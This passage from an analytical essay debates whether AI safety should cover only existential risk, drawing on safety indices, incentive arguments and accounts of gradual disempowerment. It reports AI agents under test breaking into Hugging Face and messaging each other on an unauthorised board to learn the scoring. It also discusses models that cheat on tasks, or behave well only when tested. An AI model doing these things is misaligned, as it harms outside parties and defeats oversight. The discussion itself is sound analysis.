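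aogara answered that governments and large companies would probably keep a long lead over everyone else. Their stronger AI could contain a weaker, dangerous AGI by denying it resources and exposing its plans. He also thought governments could be competent at this, and pointed out that only a handful of countries have nuclear weapons. But he conceded that if one laboratory were soon to invent a single AGI capable of destroying the world, he would be much more open to dramatic pivotal acts. He and Bensinger therefore disagree mainly about whether one deployment is likely to decide everything.

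If many deployments carry existential risk, a limit on the risk from each system gives little protection. Three independent AGIs that each have a 40% chance of killing everyone would all count as safe under the 50% limit, yet the chance that at least one of them kills everyone is 78%. Even with a 1% limit, a hundred independent deployments at that limit would carry a 63% chance of disaster. Certifying one system cannot keep the total risk down, so this requires a process that covers all deployments.

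### Where the model runs and who uses it

In *System Two Safety*, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg (2023) suggests that a safe AGI should be at least as ethical, and as aligned with human values, as a competent and highly ethical person. He admits that people should aim higher. His test involves no probability, and it concerns the AGI's character rather than what happens when somebody deploys it, which is Soares's focus.

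The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that examining a model can't settle whether it is safe. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they compare making an AI model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They think several common practices rest on the assumption that safety is a property of the model, such as companies' large investments in attacking their own models before release and policymakers' search for an amount of training computation above which models become dangerous. Their argument depends on what information a model has. A model asked to draft an email telling customers to reset their passwords has no way to tell whether a bank or a fraudster will send it, and even Legg's highly ethical person might write that email for a fraudster.

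Safety engineers have long judged systems in their setting. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety and give the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess together with the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. They use "upstream" for work on frontier models that is not tied to a particular application, such as studying whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make bombs.

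Existential risk gives people an unusually good reason to examine the model itself, not only the setting it is used in. The hot dog classifier is safe because engineers have restricted what it can do, but an AGI meant to end the acute risk period can't work under restrictions like that. A model that can evade human control may also be able to get around its developers' safeguards. The setting still matters, but it protects less against a very capable model than against an ordinary one.

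Whether a system counts as safe also depends on who controls the setting it runs in. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Zico Kolter, chief scientist of the AI safety start-up Gray Swan, says that people who host such a model themselves want it to have "reasonable alignment built in". A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can add safeguards around it. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations because of the model's powerful capabilities. The version for general use, Claude Fable 5, has safeguards that include switching to an Opus model in some cases.

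*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it, and that deciding which takes skill. This is sensible advice for choosing safeguards, but it doesn't settle what "safe" means, because someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable once all the safeguards are in place.

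### Grades for companies and ratings for models

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on how well they are preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. In the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts, among them David Krueger, assessed nine companies in six areas. One of these is "existential safety", which has four indicators:

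- whether the company has published a credible strategy for catastrophic and existential risks
- whether it monitors and controls its models during internal use
- how much relevant safety research it publishes
- how far it supports outside researchers.

Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ for existential safety and Google DeepMind a D. Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. The panel called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate" and objected that some of the most popular research helps people detect a dangerous model without preventing it from doing harm. The best grade was slightly higher than in the previous edition, in which no company scored above a D, according to The Independent. This small rise is weak evidence of improvement, because the reviewers choose their own weights for the indicators and the panel has a new member.

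None of these grades shows whether a particular model is safe. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies, so its models could be too weak to threaten humanity even though it received an F. A company with an excellent strategy could still build something lethal. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* recommends using the index to compare how vendors govern themselves, not to rank their products.

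The index as a whole uses a broad definition of AI safety. Existential safety counts for one sixth of the overall grade, the same as current harms such as breaches of privacy. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai received a C- for current harms and an F for existential safety, so anyone using the grades has to decide which kind of safety they mean.

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, compares models on measures that include how often they cheat on tasks. According to iAfrica, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. These figures are useful to a business choosing a model, but they don't convert into a probability of mass death. A very capable model might kill a billion people by going wrong only once, while a weak model may be incapable of it even if it cheats constantly.

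Anthropic comes closer to Soares's question in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models, which rate "alignment risk", the risk of harm from a model's own misaligned behaviour. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) reports no new worrying alignment properties and notes that Anthropic had rated the risk from Claude Fable 5 as very low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the rating for Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Anthropic had given Claude Opus 4.8 almost the same rating. It also rated the risk from Claude Sonnet 5 as "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

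This scale is relative and has no numbers. Different readers could apply "very low" to a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-ten-million chance of killing all eight billion people. The first would mean eight million expected deaths, ten thousand times as many as the second. Safety engineers usually avoid this problem by giving a range of probabilities for each word, as Khlaaf does for "occasional". Anthropic may have good reasons for not giving a figure, since nobody has the accident records for AGI that airlines have for aircraft. But without a figure, an outsider can't check the rating against Soares's limit or any stricter one.

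The repeated comparison with older models may matter more than the words "very low". In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz argues that alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk grows over time. He adds that the lack of a disaster so far is only modest evidence against this. Anthropic's ratings are consistent with his view, but they don't show how fast the risk is rising or how high it could get before the company would stop calling it very low.

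## What are the reasons for defining the field this narrowly?

People have given four main reasons for making existential risk the whole subject of AI safety. They argue that the harm would be large and permanent, that commercial pressure to prevent it is weak, that it is useful to give different problems different names, and that confusion could turn people against the work.

### Stakes and irreversibility

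Suppose an AI product kills 10,000 people a year and a research project could halve that number. Over ten years the project would save 50,000 lives. A second project aims to prevent a disaster that would kill all eight billion people now alive. It would save as many lives on average if it reduced the probability of the disaster by 0.000625 percentage points, or one chance in 160,000.

How hard that is depends partly on how likely the disaster was. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction at around 10–20%. If all of that were a risk of extinction, the second project would have to remove only a tiny part of it. The table shows how the share it would have to remove grows as the risk estimate falls.

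| Chance that AI kills everyone | Share of that risk the second project must remove to save 50,000 lives on average |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1 part in 32,000 |
| 10% | 1 part in 16,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 part in 160 |
| 0.001% | Five eighths |
| 0.0001% | Impossible |

In the last row, even eliminating the risk entirely would save only 8,000 lives on average. But the argument works over a wide range of estimates. Critch said in the Future of Life Institute interview that he wrote his research agenda for readers who put the risk at 1% as well as those who put it at 30%, since both groups have reason to think about it.

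Extinction can't be corrected, which makes the comparison more lopsided. People usually notice a product that kills 10,000 a year, and then courts, regulators or the manufacturer act. If they would have halved the deaths after three years anyway, the first project saves only 15,000 lives, and the second can match it with less than a third of the reduction in risk. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, warn that waiting to see how AI systems fail after release could leave the public exposed, and they worry most about failures that are irreversible or catastrophic.

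This assumes that somebody can achieve the reduction. Researchers could check the first project by counting deaths before and after it, but nobody can check the second one that way. If the second project has a one-in-1,000 chance of working, and success would cut the risk of extinction by 0.625 percentage points, it saves 50,000 lives on average, the same number as the first. If its real chance of working is one in 100,000, it saves 500. It's hard to see how a donor could test which of these probabilities is right.

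The second project might also make things worse. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch writes that research on the foundations of agency could be extremely helpful if it is aimed at the right problems, but that somebody could also misuse it, for example to build a very powerful decision-making system whose aims conflict with human existence. If a project is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero, however many lives are at stake.

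Preventing extinction matters even more if future generations count. If extinction would prevent a hundred later births for every person alive today, the reduction in risk needed to match the first project is about a hundred times smaller. The case for limiting the field to existential risk depends on counting these future people. If only people now alive count, a disaster that killed seven billion would be seven eighths as bad as one that killed everybody, so the death toll alone gives no reason to draw the line between them.

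### Priority and definition

Someone could accept every number above and still reject the narrow definition. High stakes are a reason to work on existential risk first, but they don't show that work on smaller harms falls outside AI safety.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use this distinction to answer the worry that their broad definition would draw effort away from preventing catastrophes. They reply that in a field covering harms of every size, work on catastrophic risk would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives. They suspect that it wouldn't, and Christiano would presumably expect the opposite, but the two sides could debate this within one field by comparing projects.

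A defender of the narrow definition can answer that real fields aren't so tidy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that a discipline's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and which experts politicians hear from. They also say that technical work is much easier to do and to assess on systems that already exist. They count this against a field devoted to future catastrophes, but it could equally be a reason to protect one. Researchers who can show results on today's products may otherwise get most of the attention, even if work on future catastrophes matters more.

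That protection also makes it easier to ignore reasonable objections. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million has good reason to want the field's money spent elsewhere. Her colleagues would have to answer her if the field were defined broadly, but the narrow definition lets them dismiss her argument as a proposal to leave the field. The calculation about stakes depends on estimates that nobody can yet check, so it seems unwise to settle the disagreement by definition.

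### What companies will fix on their own

A railway company whose chatbot keeps making passengers miss their trains will lose customers, so it has a reason to fix the chatbot even if no outside researcher works on it. On this view, people who want to reduce harm from AI should leave such problems to the companies and work on those that nobody has a commercial reason to solve.

Critch made part of this case in 2020, when he scored areas of AI research out of ten for how neglected they were. Robustness, meaning the ability to cope with conditions that differ from those in training, got 5 for 2015, 3 for 2020 and a predicted 1 for 2030. He argued that "myopic commercial incentives" push companies to make progress on it because they can't sell products that fail outside the laboratory. He expected research on how AI systems learn people's preferences to go from 5 to 0 over the same period. He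 gave both areas 1 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety. Critch calls these scores entirely subjective, but his reasoning doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, explain how the commercial pressure is supposed to work. If customers know how safe a product is and care about it, they will refuse to buy a dangerous one or will pay less for it. Selling it also damages the company's reputation and invites lawsuits and tighter regulation. Each of these pressures can fail. Customers can't judge the safety of a neural network themselves, just as passengers can't inspect an airliner's software, and the company may be overconfident about its product.

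These pressures are weakest for the largest disasters. An article on Lawfare explains that a company is "judgment proof" when it can't pay the full damages it owes. Suppose a company could pay at most $100 billion, and an accident with its AI would do $1 trillion of damage. A precaution that reduced the damage to $200 billion would save society $800 billion, but it would save the company nothing, because the accident would bankrupt it either way. If the accident caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue the company.

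Competition adds to the problem. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that a frontier AI company risks falling behind its rivals if it moves computing power and money from capabilities to safety. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, don't all race to cut corners on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. They expected this to be less true of AI companies, especially if one made a sudden leap so large that it no longer had to care what customers thought.

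Developers may risk causing extinction even though they would die too. In *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace imagines someone deciding whether to deploy the largest model so far, who thinks there is a 1% chance that it will threaten humanity. Calling off the project would badly damage this person's career, and they don't value humanity's future highly enough to accept that damage over a 1% chance. If they deploy the model, they take a 1% risk of their own death and impose about 80 million expected deaths on everybody else.

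Customers can make the same choice. In another of Grace's examples, someone can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. They believe systems like the AI lawyer are gradually taking power from humanity, but their own purchase makes almost no difference, so they choose the AI. People also have less reason to hold back if they expect others to go ahead anyway.

Markets do neglect existential risk, but they neglect many smaller harms for the same reason, which is that most of the damage falls on people who are not the company's customers. Askell and her co-authors mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. Courts buy software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and if it is biased, the defendants suffer. Facial recognition can suit its buyers very well and help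 them suppress political speech, and Microsoft called for it to be regulated. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are so diffuse that nobody could easily hold one company responsible.

The incentive argument therefore separates harms to customers from harms to everyone else, which is very different from separating existential risks from other risks. It gives outside researchers a reason to leave the railway chatbot alone, but not to ignore biased software in the courts.

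A defender of the narrow definition might say that the law can deal with these smaller harms after they happen. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists several recent laws that do this. An EU product liability directive, due to apply from December 2026, makes it easier for people to seek compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. In the United States, the Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid report. The Act protects the people shown in the images whether or not they are customers of the companies involved.

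No law can compensate for extinction, so that risk does need more work in advance. But the laws don't remove the need for research on other harms. People harmed by biased software can't easily claim compensation unless somebody has found a way to detect the bias. As Askell and her co-authors point out, regulators who can't assess how risky a system is may be too strict or too lenient.

### Separate names for separate problems

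Yudkowsky told Albergotti that the project of stopping AI from killing everyone should have a different name from the project of making banks' AI give fair loans. He thinks it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently, and that broader definitions make this harder.

These problems call for very different standards. Critch calculates that to be 55% sure that none of a million AI operations will lead to extinction, people would have to be about 99.99994% sure that each one won't. A bank that made one unfair decision in a million loans would be doing very well. It could also find the unfair decision afterwards, learn from it and compensate the customer.

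Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, gave Albergotti similar advice. He said that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes, and people worried about openly available models should talk about those. He guessed in 2024 that use of the word "safety" had about peaked and that people would soon start using other adjectives. But his advice doesn't reserve "AI safety" for anyone, because somebody worried about extinction who followed it would say "extinction risk" instead.

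Albergotti compares AI safety to the work of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American agency that protects workers from physical harm. He asks readers to imagine that OSHA also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs, check the safety of everything that businesses make and reduce their carbon emissions. He argues that no single agency or profession could do all that, and that the people who try to stop AI from helping terrorists build bioweapons probably shouldn't also decide how diverse the people in AI-generated pictures are.

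This is a sensible argument for dividing up the work, but it doesn't favour the narrow definition. OSHA deals with crushed fingers as well as explosions that kill dozens of people. An agency modelled on the narrow definition would ignore both. In 1972 Congress gave product safety to a separate agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Both agencies have "safety" in their names, and people tell them apart by the other words.

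Critch reaches much the same conclusion about AI. He writes that avoiding existential risk is a special case of avoiding risk, so existential safety is a special case of AI safety, though an extreme one with its own difficulties. He therefore uses his own term, "AI existential safety", and advises researchers not to announce that "AI safety" should always mean this. People will go on using "safety" in its everyday sense, as when they talk about cars that don't crash.

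He also doesn't think a separate name should set the two groups against each other. In the interview he said that many people might agree that unfair loans, for example, are less bad than human extinction, but that those who get angry when others discuss such loans slow computer science's progress towards admitting that its work can do harm at all. For decades researchers had won grants by describing only the benefits of their work, and he thought this habit made every kind of harm, including extinction, harder to discuss.

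Harding and Kirk-Giannini would object to a separate discipline for existential risk under any name, because they think large and small harms often have the same causes. But people can name a problem without founding a discipline around it. Doctors distinguish lung cancer from skin cancer, for example, even though research on the two overlaps a good deal.

Albergotti's remaining reason for separate names is political. He argues that if work on bioweapons shares a name with disputes about image generators, hostility over the images may also hurt efforts to prevent a catastrophe.

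### The fear of a backlash

Christiano had raised a related worry in a December 2022 post, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Companies were using alignment techniques to make their systems cautious and inoffensive. He was afraid that people who found these systems frustrating would equate alignment with "making AI systems inoffensive" and reject the research he thought might prevent extinction. One commenter on the post already asked whether anybody still cared about existential risk, or only about what ChatGPT said on abortion.

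Christiano separates alignment as a technique from its uses. A company that solved alignment could build a prudish chatbot or a foul-mouthed one, and as an alignment researcher he takes no side on that choice. He wants to influence only whether developers deploy systems with a significant risk of killing everyone.

Some of the backlash Christiano feared could come from people who understood the research. Another commenter pointed out that if a few large companies built nearly all AI, alignment would help them decide what everybody else's AI said and did, and people might oppose the research for that reason. Christiano replied that he expected competition to keep developers from gaining that much power. He added that people who dislike how AI helps their political opponents should push back on AI development itself rather than hope for AI that nobody can control.

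Stephen Casper, an AI researcher who works mainly on interpretability (finding out how AI models reach their outputs), answered with a post of his own. He agreed with Christiano's warning but didn't want people to conclude that existential safety had little to do with the AI of the day. Harms from existing AI matter in themselves, he wrote, for the same reason that health and poverty do. He also expected work on them to produce tools and laws that people could adapt for higher stakes:

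- Making self-driving cars safe would require better ways to detect and handle unusual situations.
- Good recommender systems, which choose what people see online, would have to work out what people truly want, which can differ from what they seem to want.
- Limiting the harm from AI weapons would require new national and international laws.
- Dealing with discriminatory AI would require legal definitions of harm and ways for victims to seek redress, and the resulting bureaucracy might also slow the release of dangerous systems.

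Casper's other reason was that the field needed allies. Several people outside it had told him that its members seemed to dismiss their concerns, which made them hesitant to get involved. He called it "empirically, overwhelmingly clear" that this neglect was causing more hostility to alignment than inoffensive chatbots were. The evidence in his post is much weaker than that, since it consists mainly of these conversations. One reader argued instead that the engineers who build AI regard many critics of its current harms as "annoying scolds", so people worried about extinction might gain by keeping their distance from those critics. Casper and this reader had different allies in mind, so both could be right.

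Christiano accepted Casper's most important claims and thought that some work on current systems might deserve top priority, but he wanted to be open about his aims. He had been writing about a way to detect when an AI model produces its answers by an abnormal process. He said that if readers thought this was meant to stop car crashes, many of his technical choices would look very strange, and trying to satisfy a reviewer who thought so would push his work in an unhealthy direction. Other readers might like the work for the same mistaken reason, and he considered it somewhat dishonest to gain support that way.

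Casper asked why a tool for finding hidden dangers in a very advanced AI might not be useful for self-driving cars. Christiano answered that he was mostly thinking about two problems that cars are unlikely to have. An AI might report what a human would believe instead of what is true, and people might have no way to check, whereas engineers can usually find out what was really on the road. An AI might also recognise a test, behave well, and act differently once it believed it was free to do as it liked. Casper argued that any misaligned model has some inputs that make it do bad things, so he expected a method that was good at finding them to help with cars too. Another commenter objected that a self-driving car that drives badly probably can't drive any better, so a tool for detecting whether an AI is being truthful would do little for it.

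Casper then accepted that improving a method in general, which may also help with cars, differs from refining it for one purpose. His point about transferable lessons is therefore strongest for general methods and weakest for the problems that worry Christiano most.

Christiano's concern for honesty is a good reason for people who work on preventing extinction to say so, but a poor reason for them to call their work simply "AI safety", because many listeners will think of cars. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Critch said that people worried about extinction had used "AI safety" as a "euphemism" for preventing it. He wasn't sure this had been a mistake when computer scientists could hardly discuss bad outcomes at all. But by 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required authors to discuss the possible harms of their research, and he thought the euphemism had become a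 real problem.

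## Which harms does the definition leave out, and how clear is its boundary?

Most of the harm that AI does today falls outside the narrow definition, and so would some enormous disasters. How much falls outside depends on whether "existential" refers only to extinction or also, as Bostrom uses it, to a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The table applies both readings to five hypothetical cases and a real one, listed last.

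| Case | Extinction only | Permanent loss of potential |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's AI system unfairly turns down applicants from one ethnic group | Outside | Outside |
| A chatbot encourages a user's delusions and contributes to his death | Outside | Outside |
| Terrorists use AI to design a virus that kills 500 million people, and societies then recover | Outside | Outside |
| A dictatorship uses AI to make its rule over the world permanent | Outside | Inside |
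| AI-run surveillance stops technological progress for good, but people otherwise live well | Outside | Inside, at least for Bostrom |
| OpenAI's agents break into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 | Outside | Outside |

The narrow definition excludes the pandemic, which would kill one in sixteen of the people now alive, just as it excludes the unfair loans. But the definition is about risk, and a disaster that isn't existential can come from a source of existential risk. People who can use AI to make a virus that kills 500 million might be able to make a worse one. Work on preventing such a pandemic therefore probably reduces existential risk too, which is much harder to argue about work on fair lending.

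The definition also leaves out genocide. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom's classification because genocide targets one group and so can never count as an existential risk, even if nobody from that group survives. Kamala Harris asked whether deepfake threats are not "existential" for the woman who receives them, and Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, takes her to be asking "safety for whom?" He argues that people who worry about existential risk speak of humanity as a whole and can overlook the marginalised groups that automated systems harm even when they run normally.

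Bostrom could answer that he was sorting risks by scope and never suggested that genocide was unimportant. That is a fair defence of his classification, but not of using it to define safety. Under that definition, helping a government carry out a genocide would not make an AI system unsafe.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board.

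The intrusion did nothing close to existential harm, but many people read it as evidence that developers could lose control of more powerful systems. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored. That sounds more like the cleaning robot that disables its own vision than like an attempt to seize power, but it isn't very reassuring, because the paperclip system in Bostrom's example also has a mundane goal.

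Someone who accepts the narrow definition can study the intrusion as part of AI safety without counting it among the harms AI safety is meant to prevent. Airlines similarly learn from near misses. But investigators can usually work out how close two aircraft came to colliding, whereas nobody knows how close the agents were to doing something humanity couldn't recover from. How much one can learn about existential risk from the incident depends on what one already believes about how people would lose control of AI.

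### Which futures count as lost potential?

The dictatorship and the halt to progress are existential catastrophes only if "potential" counts, and people need some idea of a good future to say what potential humanity has. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the usual idea comes from a small and unrepresentative group. They call its outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs:

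- **Total utilitarianism:** the right thing to do is whatever produces the most well-being in total, however many people it takes.
- **Transhumanism:** it is valuable to explore ways of living that go beyond present human biology.
- **Strong longtermism:** in some situations, people ought to choose whatever is best for the very long-term future.

Their best example is a world in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's typology puts it in the same category as near-term extinction in a nuclear war. A person who cares mostly about family and just laws might think this world had lost nothing important.

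Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes total utilitarianism. This shows that total utilitarians are a minority, but it is weaker evidence of how people view stagnation, because people can value discovery for other reasons. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of what could cause extinction or a global catastrophe from the ethical question of which futures are good.

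Counting only extinction doesn't remove value judgements altogether, as Greaves (2023) shows in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the definition has to refer to *premature* extinction. Human beings might also evolve into another species or be replaced by some other kind of being. Greaves thinks this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the successors are also intelligent and sentient. Her improved definition is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

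Under that wording, an AI that killed every human and then led a rich conscious life of its own would not have caused an existential catastrophe. Most people would presumably want AI safety to cover this case. A definition that counts only humans would cover it, but would also involve a judgement about whose survival matters.

The objection to "potential" is stronger in some cases than in others. People with very different values can agree that a permanent, oppressive dictatorship would be a terrible loss, but they are much less likely to agree that a comfortable world without progress would be one.

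### Permanence and hindsight

A dictatorship that ruled the world for 1,000 years and then fell would not be an existential catastrophe on either reading if humanity fully recovered. If the population stayed at eight billion and people lived 80 years on average, about 100 million people would be born each year. That is around 100 billion people born under the regime, more than twelve times as many as are alive today.

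Greaves considers a definition without such a sharp cut-off, under which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Whether the 1,000-year dictatorship counts as one then depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. If humanity had 2,000 years left, all equally good, the dictatorship would ruin half of them. If it had a million, the dictatorship would ruin only 0.1%, although the people living under it would suffer just as much.

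Nobody could be certain at the time of an event that it met this definition. Greaves imagines a totalitarian regime that has used AI to take over the world and looks very likely to last forever. People would naturally call the takeover an existential catastrophe, but they couldn't be sure as long as the regime might still fall. She points out that people can still talk about existential *risk*. If a takeover would probably destroy most of the value of the future, making it less likely reduces existential risk, however the takeover would later be classified.

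Judging events by their actual consequences also means that helping somebody across a road could be an existential catastrophe under this definition. The help slightly changes who meets whom, and so which people are born, and one of those people might found a permanent dictatorship a century later. An unfairly refused loan could have the same effect, so almost any harm might turn out to be existential by accident. One solution is to count only consequences that people could have predicted.

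Greaves thinks it may be more natural to use expected value, which weighs each possible future by its probability. Suppose a takeover has a 90% chance of being permanent, and permanent rule would destroy nearly all the value of the future. The takeover would remove about 90% of the future's expected value, so people could call it an existential catastrophe on the day it happened. But if the regime collapsed ten years later, humanity would have recovered from an existential catastrophe, which is supposed to be impossible.

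### Decisive and accumulative risk

Whether a consequence is predictable matters for AI safety because some researchers think ordinary social harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. Most people treat social harms and existential risk as separate subjects. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, for example, said in a 2023 interview that his concerns about existential risk differed from the concerns of Timnit Gebru, who is known for her work on AI ethics, and that hers were not "existentially serious".

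Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes this as an example of a division she rejects. She distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The "decisive" kind is abrupt and enormous, such as a superintelligent system turning the world into paperclips. In the "accumulative" kind, many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to cope, until an event it might once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from.

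She illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

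Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread fast, but because the world recovered, it is weak evidence that the damage would be permanent.

She also leaves the question of how much disruption is too much to later work, and suggests testing her hypothesis with computer simulations. So the story describes a possible route to catastrophe without showing how likely it is. She sees no inherent reason to think it less plausible than a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, but there is little evidence for either.

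Part of the disagreement is about what the word "catastrophe" means. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as saying that he means "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in total. Someone who agreed with Ord could still accept her story by calling the final collapse the catastrophe and treating the earlier harms as its causes.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future that may never have a visible crisis. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work.

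In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems did most jobs better and more cheaply, people would lose their main source of income, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A company that insisted on keeping humans in charge would probably lose business to one that didn't.

Governments also depend on their citizens to pay taxes as workers and to serve as police officers and soldiers, who can refuse to obey. A government that lived off taxes on AI profits and used machines to keep order could ignore the public. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and so rely less on their people.

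Kulveit and colleagues think that having the state share out the wealth AI produces would only move the problem from the economy to politics, because people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They also think that aligning each AI system with its owner wouldn't be enough, for much the same reason as in Critch's comparison with pollution from cars.

They describe two possible outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may live as well as they do now, or better, but no longer have much say over what the economy produces or what the government does. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and humanity could die out.

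If only extinction counts, the narrow definition excludes the first outcome and includes the second only if it kills everyone. If lost potential counts, the definition includes both as long as they are permanent. Relative disempowerment then raises the same difficulty as the comfortable world without progress. Healthy, rich people might not mind having lost control of the future, and whether this is a catastrophe depends on how much that control is worth.

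### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit's group leave out resistance. He says they describe feedback that makes matters worse but ignore feedback that would slow the process. In his view, people respond to what they think a technology will do to them, and they can organise against it. He expects fear of very advanced AI to cause major upheaval before the technology arrives.

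Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the danger and coordinate to stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that countries that held back might fall behind those that didn't. But Jedlička is right that neither work shows these pressures would be stronger than people's resistance to them.

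*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could shrink too subtly for anyone to notice before people had given up their authority. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment and ways to detect it early, perhaps by tracking changes over time.

Some evidence about individuals comes from *Who's in Charge?*, in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, or that the user was leaving moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of the worst conversations, Claude confirmed users' elaborate fantasies of persecution.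 Other users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them, and one said "it wasn't me".

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, possibly because different people were submitting ratings. Users also approved of the moderate and severe cases more often than average, which is a problem for Jedlička's argument because people are less likely to resist something they enjoy.

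Sharma and colleagues connect their findings to gradual disempowerment. They expect people working with AI to outcompete people working alone before AI agents replace both. If the work people produce with AI doesn't reflect their values, the economy and culture could drift away from human values while people are still employed. Sharma and colleagues can't tell from their data whether this is happening, because they mostly measured the potential for harm in individual conversations. Individual cases, such as a man letting Claude write his love letters, are also far from humanity losing control of its future.

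### How ordinary harms re-enter the definition

If Kasirzadeh or Kulveit's group is right, the narrow definition covers some harms it seemed to leave out, because they can help cause an existential catastrophe. Unfair lending could widen inequality and reduce people's trust in institutions. A chatbot that encourages delusions affects one user the way manipulative AI affects the whole public in Kasirzadeh's scenario. She concludes that separating social risks from existential ones is unsound, and that researchers should pay as much attention to how social harms build up as to superintelligence.

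Some people who worried about extinction had already come close to this view. In his 2020 interview, which jbkjr quotes, Critch said many ways of destroying the world would take years and wouldn't resemble a car crash. He added that people often call the work of preventing them "ethics".

But the narrow definition counts these harms only as possible causes of an existential catastrophe. Suppose two banks use AI systems that treat the same number of loan applicants unfairly, one in a stable country and the other in a country close to civil war. Under the definition, only the second bank might matter, and only because it could contribute to a wider collapse. That reason will seem strange to anyone who objects to unfair lending because of what it does to the applicants.

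The definition still leaves out some social harms. Kasirzadeh herself says that some have no existential implications, so researchers would have to show how a particular harm leads to catastrophe. They have done this in more detail for job losses than for most other harms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a sequence in which AI becomes widespread, replaces human workers and leaves people unable to pay for what they need to survive. The link from unfair lending to the end of civilisation is much vaguer, and an unfair loan doesn't count as an existential risk unless somebody could have predicted that link.

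### Does an unclear boundary matter?

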